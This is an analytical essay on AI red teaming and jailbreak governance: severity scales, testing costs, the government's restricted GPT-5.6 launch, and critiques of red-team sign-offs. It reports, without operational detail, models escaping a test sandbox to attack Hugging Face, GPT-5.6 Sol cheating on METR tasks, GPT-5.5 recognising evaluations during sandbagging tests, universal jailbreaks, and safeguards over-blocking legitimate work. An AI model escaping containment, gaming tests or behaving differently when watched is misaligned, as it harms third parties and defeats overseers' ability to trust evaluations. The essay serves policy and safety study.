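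CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes another scale, this time for the US government. Its axes are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak). Depth, the most useful addition, separates a jailbreak that works for one question from one that keeps working through a long conversation or a long task the model does by itself.

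| What the scale counts | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Unlocks | Not counted |
| Range of tasks or subjects | Breadth | Universality | 30% of the score |
| Number of companies and models affected | Not counted | Not counted | 40% of the score |
| Quality of the answers | Part of capability gain | Not counted separately | 30% of the score |
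| Skill needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Part of diffusion | Not counted |
| How easily attackers can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Not counted |
| Whether it lasts through long tasks | Not counted separately | Depth | Not counted |

The industry has moved towards something like Anthropic's version. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up, proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

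Security professionals have learned not to rely on scores like these alone. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research which found that choosing flaws to fix by their CVSS severity was no better than choosing at random. The US government has since stopped basing federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS. One reason is that severity scores leave out whether anyone is using a flaw, so specialists built a separate system that estimates the chance of an attack within the next 30 days. None of the three jailbreak scales in the table counts observed misuse either.

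Resilient Cyber adds that the same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that can operate a company's systems than in a customer-service chatbot. It also warns that a scale owned by AI developers will lack credibility, and would prefer to merge the work with a project at OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, but the concern is reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer that grades its own model decides what counts as an existing tool, and that decision can reduce a jailbreak's score to zero.

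### The data that would settle it

AI developers probably already hold much of the missing evidence. For each reported jailbreak, they know when they received the report, when they blocked the technique and when, if ever, it became public. With those dates for a few hundred jailbreaks, researchers could repeat the 2010 study of software patches and see whether publication makes AI developers fix problems faster too. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would provide some of this data by publishing repair times.

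Developers could also search their stored traffic for uses of a jailbreak before and after it was published, as Bilge and Dumitras did with malicious files. They would have to search soon after publication, because some developers delete traffic quickly. Anthropic, for example, keeps business customers' traffic for only 30 days. The search would show whether attackers already had the technique and how many more people tried it once it was public. It would miss anyone using a downloaded model, because the developer has no record of that use.

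Bounty programmes could measure rediscovery by counting duplicates. If two teams search independently, and one finds *a* jailbreaks, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the total number within reach is roughly *a* × *b* / *m*. For teams that find 20 and 15, with 5 in common, the estimate is 60. Real teams tend to look in the same places, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, but even a rough figure would help in deciding whether to publish. If only a few jailbreaks are within reach, fixing each one makes the model noticeably safer, and publication is more likely to be worth the risk. If there are thousands, each fix achieves little, and publishing a prompt mostly saves attackers the work of finding one.

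Researchers also need to measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do. They could give one group the best open-weight model and another a frontier model with its safeguards off, then ask both to break into the same isolated test network. Each group should include beginners and experts, since a jailbreak may help beginners much more than experts, or the reverse. At least for hacking, this would replace the reviewer's judgement of the added capability with a measurement. For biological weapons, researchers would have to use harmless substitute tasks, and people would argue about how well those matched the real ones.

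The most direct test would be for a clearinghouse to publish low-severity jailbreaks after either 30 or 90 days, chosen at random for each one, then compare how soon developers fixed them and how often people misused them. It could not responsibly do this with the most dangerous jailbreaks, so it would have the weakest evidence about the jailbreaks the two camps disagree on most.

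## The case that testing costs too much and delays release

Most people who say that testing holds back AI models object to governments deciding when a model has been tested enough, not to companies doing red teaming. OpenAI, for example, spent heavily on red teaming GPT-5.6 before its launch in June 2026, then criticised in the launch announcement how the US government was limiting access to the model.

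### Who objects, and to what

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted a restricted launch as a short-term step but did not want it to become "the long-term default", because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was milder on X, writing, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (quoted in Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

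Others object on legal or commercial grounds. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, argues that the government's supposedly voluntary testing programme is "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), from the geopolitical risk firm Stratfor, warns that limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. The second fear has some support. Sobhan reports that after Claude Fable 5 went offline, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

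The Trump administration has raised the same concern about its own policy. The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. President Trump had put off signing an earlier version of the order because he worried that it could weaken America's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

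None of these critics argues that developers should test less. Anthropic, which lost more from government intervention than anyone else, asked for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers. It wanted the process to be transparent enough for customers to know what access they can count on.

The opposing camp wants compulsory testing. In September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports, FAR.AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". It asked for mandatory audits by independent bodies under binding government standards.

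### From a reporting duty to a voluntary review

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their red-team test results to the federal government. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Developers did not have to wait for a response before releasing a model, so the requirement added paperwork but probably caused little delay. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

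His own order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), came on June 2, 2026. It opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", then sets up a review of models that are unusually good at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or clearance before release.

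The order places the 30 days before a model's release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, although PBS described them as coming before the public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days, depending on how long those partners have exclusive access. But a developer can run its own tests during the government's, so the 30 days need not add a month to the schedule.

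The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to carry out and document adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any such model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses one. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Act does not require approval before release or set a minimum period for the tests. For a company that already red-teams its models, the added work is mostly documentation. By the summer of 2026, this binding duty was not holding up releases, but a voluntary programme in the United States was about to delay them.

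### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 25, 2026, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the White House cybersecurity and science policy offices wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month by then. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer, or to start with only about 20. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees the approvals were going "customer by customer".

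The limited release began on June 26. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone on July 9, which was 13 days after the first customers got it. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration, a White House official objected: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the companies.

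That accurately describes the June 2 order. But when OpenAI received the request, a government order had kept Fable 5 offline for almost two weeks, and OpenAI had little reason to risk refusing.

The written rules did not become much clearer afterwards. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described weeks of uncertainty about how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress). Five Democratic senators complained of "opaque" oversight in a letter announced on August 4 (*Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, Office of Senator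 Gillibrand, 2026).

The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a policy meant to get models tested could keep AISI, the British institute, from testing American models before their release.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress is considering whether to replace this arrangement with law. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in late 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), who compared the proposals on December 4 in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a full licensing regime and think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

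Two other bills would also let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before even their own staff could use them. MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the checking to independent verification organisations.

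People who worry about delay have most reason to oppose MONITOR, because it would block any release that lacked approval. However, a licence with published criteria and a deadline might be quicker than unwritten negotiation, such as OpenAI had in June. The most important details are how long the regulator may take to answer and what happens if it misses the deadline.

The administration keeps adding its own requirements. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

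### What the testing costs, and what it doesn't

Critics of testing often add together several costs that have different causes, and some of them would remain if nobody ran a single test.

Computing time is the easiest cost to estimate. OpenAI says it used automated attackers to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, spending the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $1.4 million. This is very little for a leading developer. Bove reports that investors valued Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, at $965 billion in May 2026. Heavy computing also doesn't have to take long, since 10,000 of these chips could do all the work in about three days.

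Skilled staff are harder to find. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams. It is also setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. These people could have been improving the model or building other products. But most of this effort went into building and maintaining safeguards, which a company would need even if it left all the attacking to outsiders.

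Safeguards burden users when they block harmless requests, and Anthropic's repair after the Amazon report made this happen more often. OpenAI warned customers that GPT-5.6's safeguards might block legitimate security work and would delay some answers while a larger model reviewed the conversation. CNAS argues that developers often have to overcorrect like this to defend against modern jailbreaks.

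Red teaming is partly responsible for unnecessary blocks, since developers tighten classifiers to stop the jailbreaks it finds. But testing can also reduce them. One stated purpose of the GPT-5.6 preview was to check whether legitimate users could still do their normal work, so that OpenAI could remove unnecessary blocks before the wider release. A developer without such data might make its safeguards far too strict to be safe.

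Delay also costs customers money. OpenAI held back all three sizes of GPT-5.6, including the middle one, Terra, which it described as about as good as its older GPT-5.5 at half the price. A business that would have switched to Terra on June 26 but had to wait until July 9 paid roughly double for the same work for 13 days. It is not obvious what the public gained from keeping Terra back if GPT-5.5 was already on sale, although OpenAI reported that all three sizes had become much better at hacking tasks when given more time to reason.

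The effect of delay on defenders of computer systems is harder to judge. OpenAI said that Sol, the largest version, was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. If OpenAI is right, each week of delay leaves some flaws unrepaired for longer.

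However, attackers have to wait too, and a limited release can give selected defenders a head start. The June 2 order aims for this, and names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those who should get help from the new models. Few of them can have been among the first 20 companies, so the limited release helped well-connected defenders and hurt the rest, at least for 13 days.

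Small developers are least able to absorb these costs. The attacks can be cheap (FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 for under $300), but a small company cannot easily keep engineers in Washington or staff a reporting desk overnight. Such costs do not shrink much with company size. A programme costing $1.4 million would take 0.1% of a $1.4 billion budget and 14% of a $10 million one.

Lawmakers have mostly avoided this problem by covering only very large or very capable models. The American threshold is less reassuring to small developers than the European one because it is classified, so they cannot work out in advance whether their models will cross it. Small firms also lose out as customers, since a short list of approved partners is unlikely to include them.

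### How long testing takes

The best-known figures come from a Financial Times report of April 2025. According to City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4, but by 2025 it was giving them days, sometimes less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless". Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), adds that the newspaper had eight sources and that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

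Most of the later figures are longer, but they measure different things.

| Case | What the period covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Access for safety testers | Six months |
| OpenAI's models in early 2025 | Access for safety testers | Days, sometimes under a week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI's search until its first universal jailbreak | Six hours |
| GPT-5.6, before June 26, 2026 | OpenAI's own attacks and repairs | "Multiple weeks" |
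| GPT-5.6, before June 26, 2026 | Previews for the government | About a month |
| GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 9, 2026 | Limited release, with more government testing | 13 days |
| Order of June 2, 2026 | Voluntary government access before release to partners | Up to 30 days |

If testers had only days in 2025, they cannot have delayed OpenAI's releases by much that year. Someone who thinks testing is too slow could answer that OpenAI shortened it because it had been delaying releases, which may well be true of GPT-4. But that would also mean a company under competitive pressure can cut its testing time by more than 90% when it wants to, so voluntary testing is unlikely to delay products for long. A government review could delay them longer, because the company can't shorten it.

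AISI needed six hours to find a serious weakness in GPT-5.5, which suggests that expert testers can find such problems very early and that even a short test is worth having. Most of the calendar time probably comes afterwards, while the developer repairs the safeguard, checks that it still allows ordinary requests and has someone attack it again. A developer could save some of this time by giving outside testers an earlier version of the model, but the safeguards may change before launch, and the testers would then have to repeat part of their work.

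### When the flaw turns up after launch

Supporters of testing reply that a flaw causes more disruption if somebody finds it late. Their obvious example is the 19 days customers spent without Fable 5. By then people had built the model into their work, and Anthropic had to design a fix while negotiating with the government.

A rough calculation shows how much early testing would have to achieve to be worth its delay. Suppose that *D* extra days of testing before launch have a probability *p* of preventing a shutdown of *L* days, and that a day offline after launch does *k* times as much damage as a day's delay before it. The extra testing pays for itself if

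*p* × *k* × *L* > *D*

If a day offline is as bad as a day's delay (*k* = 1), another week of testing would need at least a 37% chance of preventing a 19-day shutdown to justify the delay. If a day offline is three times as bad, a 12% chance is enough. The calculation leaves out any harm attackers do before the developer learns of the flaw. For a serious flaw, that harm could easily matter more than the lost days.

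The weak point is *p*. The government had a chance to test Fable 5 before its release, and GPT-5.6 had a restricted launch despite a month of previews. It is not clear in either case that another week of red teaming would have changed the government's mind. Anthropic has nevertheless offered officials earlier access to its future models, which Bove reads as an attempt to avoid more delays. The offer seems sensible, but mostly because it gives the two sides time to argue about a finding before customers depend on the model.

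Fable 5 is also a risky example for supporters of testing to cite, because the flaw seems to have been minor. A critic could fairly say that if Amazon had tested less, nobody would have reported the flaw and customers would have kept the model. But Amazon could not have known how minor the flaw was until it looked, and the next one may be worse.

### Accidents during capability tests

Testing also harmed outsiders in 2026. In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased successor in an environment that was meant to be closed. ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) reports that the models, which had no guardrails and had been told to look for software flaws, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Jeffrey Ladish, director of the testing organisation Palisade Research, said the models understood that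 OpenAI did not want this and "did it anyway".

Mistakes in setting up tests also gave models from Anthropic and Meta access to real systems, according to 杨's article *AI模型"越狱"事件频发，网络安全测试标准面临重构* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Irregular, the private firm that has tested models for OpenAI, was responsible for some of those mistakes.

In CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Matt Fredrikson points out that the escapes happened while developers were measuring hacking ability with the safeguards off, not during safety testing. Fredrikson, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also runs Gray Swan AI, a company that organises red-teaming contests, so he has a business interest in the distinction. But the distinction is real, and it matters because with the safeguards off, only the test environment's containment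 protects everybody else.

People disagree about how to make such tests safer. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Wallstreetcn that some models may need controlled access to the real internet, since an artificial environment can give a misleading picture of what they can do. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, was more wary and said models tested on the internet had already done damage. OpenAI plans to watch its most capable unreleased models more closely and to alert its security team within 30 minutes of unusual behaviour. Yang expects all this to raise the cost of safety compliance across the industry.

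These accidents are a good reason for spending more on each capability test, and perhaps for running fewer of the riskiest ones, but not for releasing models with less testing, because a model that can break out of a test environment can presumably do similar things when working for a customer. Unlike the critics of testing, the coalition behind the September letter to the Senate cited models escaping human oversight as a reason to examine them more thoroughly before deployment, including by outsiders. It did not address the fact that some of the escapes happened during examinations, one of them while an outside firm was helping.

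### How to tell whether testing is the bottleneck

A release has to wait for the slowest of several jobs done at the same time. If red teaming takes 30 days, it causes no delay when the developer needs 40 days to prepare its servers, but it adds ten days when everything else is ready after 20. The length of a test is therefore a poor guide to the delay it causes unless one also knows what else was unfinished.

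Developers could settle much of the argument by publishing when each model finished training, when each round of testing began and ended, when the repairs were done, when there was enough computing capacity, and when the model went on sale. A shortage of capacity can limit a release. OpenAI planned to offer an especially fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but only to selected customers at first, because it did not yet have enough of the hardware.

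For government reviews, the days officials spend testing should be counted separately from the days they spend deciding. If CAISI needed all 13 days of GPT-5.6's limited release for its tests, more testers or computers might have shortened the wait. If it finished testing in four days and spent the other nine in meetings, hiring testers would have barely shortened the wait, while clearer criteria would have shortened it a great deal.

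OpenAI's cuts to testing time in 2025 offer another way to check whether testing delays release. If testing had been the bottleneck, the time between the end of training and release should have fallen by about as much as testing time did. A much smaller drop would mean something else was delaying release. OpenAI has the dates to make this comparison.

Researchers could also compare how long models just above and just below the government's threshold for review take to reach the public. If those above it took three weeks longer, the review would be the likely cause. A gap of a day or two would suggest that the review mostly runs alongside other work. Only the government and the developers could currently make this comparison, because the threshold is classified.

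## The case that a red-team sign-off misleads

Critics who call red teaming "security theater" would accept slower, more expensive testing as long as nobody treated the result as proof of safety.

### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made the charge in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) after comparing what companies and researchers had published. They searched reports and news stories for recent exercises and found six. Microsoft had tested Bing Chat, OpenAI GPT-4, DeepMind Gopher, and Anthropic the first two versions of Claude. The sixth was the 2023 DEF CON contest. They also collected 104 papers on red teaming and jailbreaks.

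They asked the same questions of every exercise: how the organisers defined red teaming and success, who the testers were, which version of the model they had, which risks they looked for, how much time and computing power they had, and what happened to their findings. They sorted the 104 papers by method of attack and kind of risk. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone would reject, such as leaking private data.

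The exercises had little in common. Some were a single round, while others used early results to decide what to test next. Most testers had a broad brief, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Developers hoped this would produce variety, but some testers who were short of time kept returning to risks they could easily expose. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two of the companies' exercises lasted six or seven months. The short exercises could miss a weakness that takes a day to expose, yet a company could describe its model as "red-teamed" after either kind.

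Only three of the six organisers published examples of the harmful answers, and only one published its full set of 38,961 attacks. None gave the complete cost. Every exercise found bad behaviour, but no developer withheld its model as a result. Companies often did not say exactly what they had fixed or whether the fix had worked. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become "an approval-stamping process", in which a company cites the exercise as an assurance without giving details.

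The lack of a cancelled release is weaker evidence than it sounds. A developer that finds and repairs a fault has good reason to go ahead with the release, and a search of public reports would miss any model that a company quietly shelved. The missing details matter more, because without them outsiders can't tell whether a fault was repaired or neglected. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but say it "verges on security theater" when people offer it as the answer to every safety concern.

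### Testing the model and missing the product

Majumdar and colleagues argue that even a thorough test of a model misses much of what can go wrong, because failures can also come from the product a company builds around the model, the employees who run it and the users who come to rely on it. The library's chatbot, for example, might never name a murderer, while the search tool attached to it displays full plot summaries. Or the staff might ignore its spoiler alerts because most have been false alarms. A red team that tested only the model would miss both problems.

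They propose red teaming at seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. During maintenance it would check whether the system's performance is drifting and whether anyone still reads the alerts. At retirement it would look at what happens to stored data, and to users who move to a replacement and expect it to behave like the old system.

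The paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how many more failures broader testing would catch. Majumdar and colleagues concede that methods from computer security may not transfer to AI. A programme this broad is also hard to finish, and "we red-teamed every stage" could become as vague a sign-off as the one it replaced. Still, AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards supports the paper's main point, because some of the weaknesses it found were in product settings rather than the model.

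### The hackers' version

*The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* complains in a chapter titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit" that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure". The Almanack comes from DEF CON Franklin, a joint project of the hacker conference and the University of Chicago. According to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025), Franklin released it in early February 2025, shortly before heads of state and AI executives met in Paris to discuss safety.

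Most of the argument comes from Sven Cattell, who ran the DEF CON contests of 2023 and 2024. Red teaming looks for problems nobody has thought of, unlike ordinary software tests, which check for known ones. But when governments ask companies to "red team" a model before release, Cattell writes, companies in practice run a set of evaluations and report the scores. These evaluations check for known problems, so calling them red teaming wrongly implies that the companies also searched for unknown ones.

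Cattell adds that outsiders cannot properly red-team a model unless its documentation describes what the model should and shouldn't do, and that most documentation doesn't. No team, whether at Microsoft, Stanford or NIST, can cover every possible input.

Cattell still wants people to attack models. He proposes a permanent disclosure programme in which anyone can report a flaw, along with statistical evidence that the safeguard is too easy to break. Reports could also criticise the developer's own tests. He compares this with the law on medical devices, which in his account asks for vague "best efforts" before a product's release but has detailed requirements for disclosure programmes. In the 2024 DEF CON contest, 48 of the nearly 500 participants earned bounties, and the top earner had never heard of model evaluations before. Cattell leads the group that runs these contests, so he has an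 interest in the remedy. Disclosure also suits everyday mistakes better than flaws that could help someone make biological weapons, because learning of those after release may be too late.

### Showing that a risk is in hand

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, ask why anyone believes companies' safety claims if the tests cannot guarantee safety. They work in security studies at Charles University in Prague and draw on research on terrorism and migration, where routine risk management lets the people in charge claim that a threat is under control. They argue that AI companies similarly acknowledge the public's fears, point to red teaming as action already under way, and carry on developing their products.

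The argument starts from the fact that nobody can test every path through a large program, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of branches. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no branches has just over a million paths, and one with 40 has more than a trillion. Testing a language model likewise covers only a sample of what people might ask, so any conclusion about the rest is a prediction.

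Spelda and Stritecky think the companies' approach persuaded President Biden. They read his 2023 executive order as accepting red teaming and alignment (training a model to follow human preferences) as sufficient for AI safety, which seems to go too far. Feffer and colleagues count eight mentions of red teaming in the order, so officials clearly gave it a central place. But the order also told the Commerce Department and other agencies to develop the standards the practice lacked, which suggests officials did not consider red teaming finished. Companies may also cite red teaming simply because it is the best evidence they have. A sincere sign-off can mislead too, and recent test reports show at least four ways this can happen.

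### The test was too narrow

Developers publish a "system card" with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private organisations attacked the model's safeguards over more than a month, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings before launch. OpenAI's automated search also produced a universal jailbreak. With blocking switched off, a model under this jailbreak solved 83% of a set of hacking tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10% at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them.

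Taken alone, these results make the safeguards look stronger than they are, because the 0% applies only to one attack that OpenAI had already worked on stopping. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and some let the model complete long tasks such as finding flaws and writing exploits. OpenAI tried to block each one, but AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI can therefore truthfully say it dealt with every finding from its private testers while many other jailbreaks remain.

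As in its work on biological safeguards, AISI had inside access, so real attackers would probably need longer. Such differences are common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results can change significantly with the makeup of the red team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use.

### The tester was not independent

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began its report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a warning about its own independence. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation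 as "robust formal oversight".

METR had put the same notice on its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. Its 2025 report on GPT-5 went through a similar review. When a reader asked about that report online, Sato, a METR staff member, said they had removed details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato said the removals did not affect the conclusions or the tone.

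There is no sign that OpenAI changed a verdict, but outsiders have to take METR's word for that, and any tester who hopes to examine the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer. Feffer and colleagues write that an in-house team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests, while an outside team may recommend it but usually has no power to block the release itself.

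Testers also rely on developers for evidence. OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that its GPT-5 results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR's main measurement is an estimate of the longest software task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or breaking its rules. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR trusted neither number. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

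### The product changed afterwards

In six hours, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it gave AISI kept the institute from verifying the final setup before the model's release.

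The changes probably made GPT-5.5 safer. OpenAI also reports that the launch version blocked every verified, high-severity hacking jailbreak that other outside testers had found in separate campaigns. But AISI had found a jailbreak that worked on every request, and it could not confirm that OpenAI had fixed it. A customer could correctly be told that AISI had tested the model, even though the safeguards it tested were no longer in use.

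Other results in the same card also come from a slightly different version of the product on sale. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested a "representative checkpoint", a version of the model saved before it was final. OpenAI generally treated results for GPT-5.5 as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same model with more computing power, and tested Pro separately only where it thought the difference might matter. These shortcuts are reasonable, but they make the sign-off depend on the developer's judgement that the differences don't matter.

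### Readers took "nothing found" to mean "safe"

METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 was about catastrophic loss of control, including whether such models could automate AI research or spread copies of themselves without permission. TLDR AI's *OpenAI GPT-5, Cursor CLI, Grok ads* (2025), an issue of a technology newsletter, reported that METR had found GPT-5 to lack, "by a large margin", the capabilities needed to pose catastrophic risk. The newsletter did not mention the evaluation's scope, so a reader could easily assume that METR had also ruled out other catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons.

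OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing. Android Central's headline, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, similarly turned this comparison with an older model into a claim that the danger was under control. The article reported that Astra had found and exploited two previously unknown software flaws during testing.

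Sometimes a clean result should raise suspicion. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test, and in one group of tasks it found no sandbagging, for the first time with an OpenAI model. However, in 52% of samples from another sandbagging test, the model explicitly remarked that it might be undergoing an evaluation, sometimes naming the type of test. This makes it hard to know how the model would behave when it suspected nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassured METR because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR could worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that, even when a model hides nothing, some harms are too rare for a fixed set of test questions of any practical size to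 rule out.

### What defenders of testing reply

Much of the evidence against these sign-offs comes from the developers and testers themselves. OpenAI disclosed AISI's jailbreaks and the failed check of GPT-5.5, and says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. METR put its warning at the top of its report. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling red teaming a "qualitative approach" that can prepare the way for quantitative tests. Because these organisations publish so much about the limits of their tests, it is hard to accuse them of testing only for show.

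Where a result appears in a report matters, though. The GPT-5.6 card opens with the six points OpenAI considers most important. One is that the safeguard testing was more intensive than for any earlier release and that OpenAI reproduces, fixes and retests jailbreaks as people report them. AISI's success in every round appears on page 77 of 80. Someone who reads only the opening learns how much testing there was but misses its least flattering result.

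Defenders also point out that a flawed test can find real faults. Feffer and colleagues agree. In every exercise they studied, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. AISI's six hours of testing GPT-5.5 led to several changes in the model's safeguards, which may protect people whether or not anyone believes the sign-off. These benefits are a good reason not to abolish red teaming, but Feffer, Majumdar and Cattell all want to improve it, and the benefits do not resolve their complaint that people conclude too much from the results.

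### What a better report would contain

If the main problem is that people misread the results, better reporting may be enough. Feffer and colleagues list questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The questions include which version of the model is under test, what level of risk is acceptable, whether the testers' resources match a real attacker's, who must make the repairs, and how anyone will know they worked. Feffer and colleagues also want every report to cover at least four things, which OpenAI's account of the jailbreak testing for GPT-5.6 covers unevenly.

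| What a report should cover | What OpenAI published about GPT-5.6's jailbreak tests |
|---|---|
| Resources used | Over 700,000 hours of chip time and more than a month of private testing, but no staff hours or costs |
| Success against goals set beforehand | What counts as a universal jailbreak, but not how many the testers found or how many would be too many |
| Repairs | A statement that it dealt with the private testers' findings and worked on AISI's, with before-and-after figures for one attack |
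| Other tests of the same model | More than 60 pages |

This is much more than most companies in the 2024 comparison disclosed, but readers still can't tell even roughly how many jailbreaks the private testers found.

Majumdar and colleagues propose adding standard flaw reports and a centre that forwards each report to subscribers by subject. Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for example, and a government agency to anything involving hacking. The FLARE-AI form already does part of this. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* offers its public exercises partly as an answer to such criticisms. Spelda and Stritecky suggest using small, specialised models where possible, because a red team can cover a few tasks more fully. That might work for a tool that matches candidates to jobs, but not for a general assistant, which people buy for its wide range of uses.

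Better reports would help most with narrow tests and careless readers, but they would not make testers independent or stop a product from changing after its test. Independence would require a contract that lets testers publish their conclusions without the developer's approval. To keep the test results valid, the developer would have to leave the safeguards unchanged between the last test and the launch, or have the testers check them again. The US government's demand that frontier developers hire outside safety auditors by December 31 may help, but less so if each company can choose and dismiss its own auditors.

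### Whether a sign-off changes anyone's decision

There is little direct evidence that it does. Critics have documented weak tests far better than misplaced confidence.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group drew on an internal version of the company's report on GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards when it found that the safeguards reduced the risks sufficiently. This is the clearest link between test results and a decision, but OpenAI doesn't say what the group would have concluded without the results, and nothing shows that its members were overconfident.

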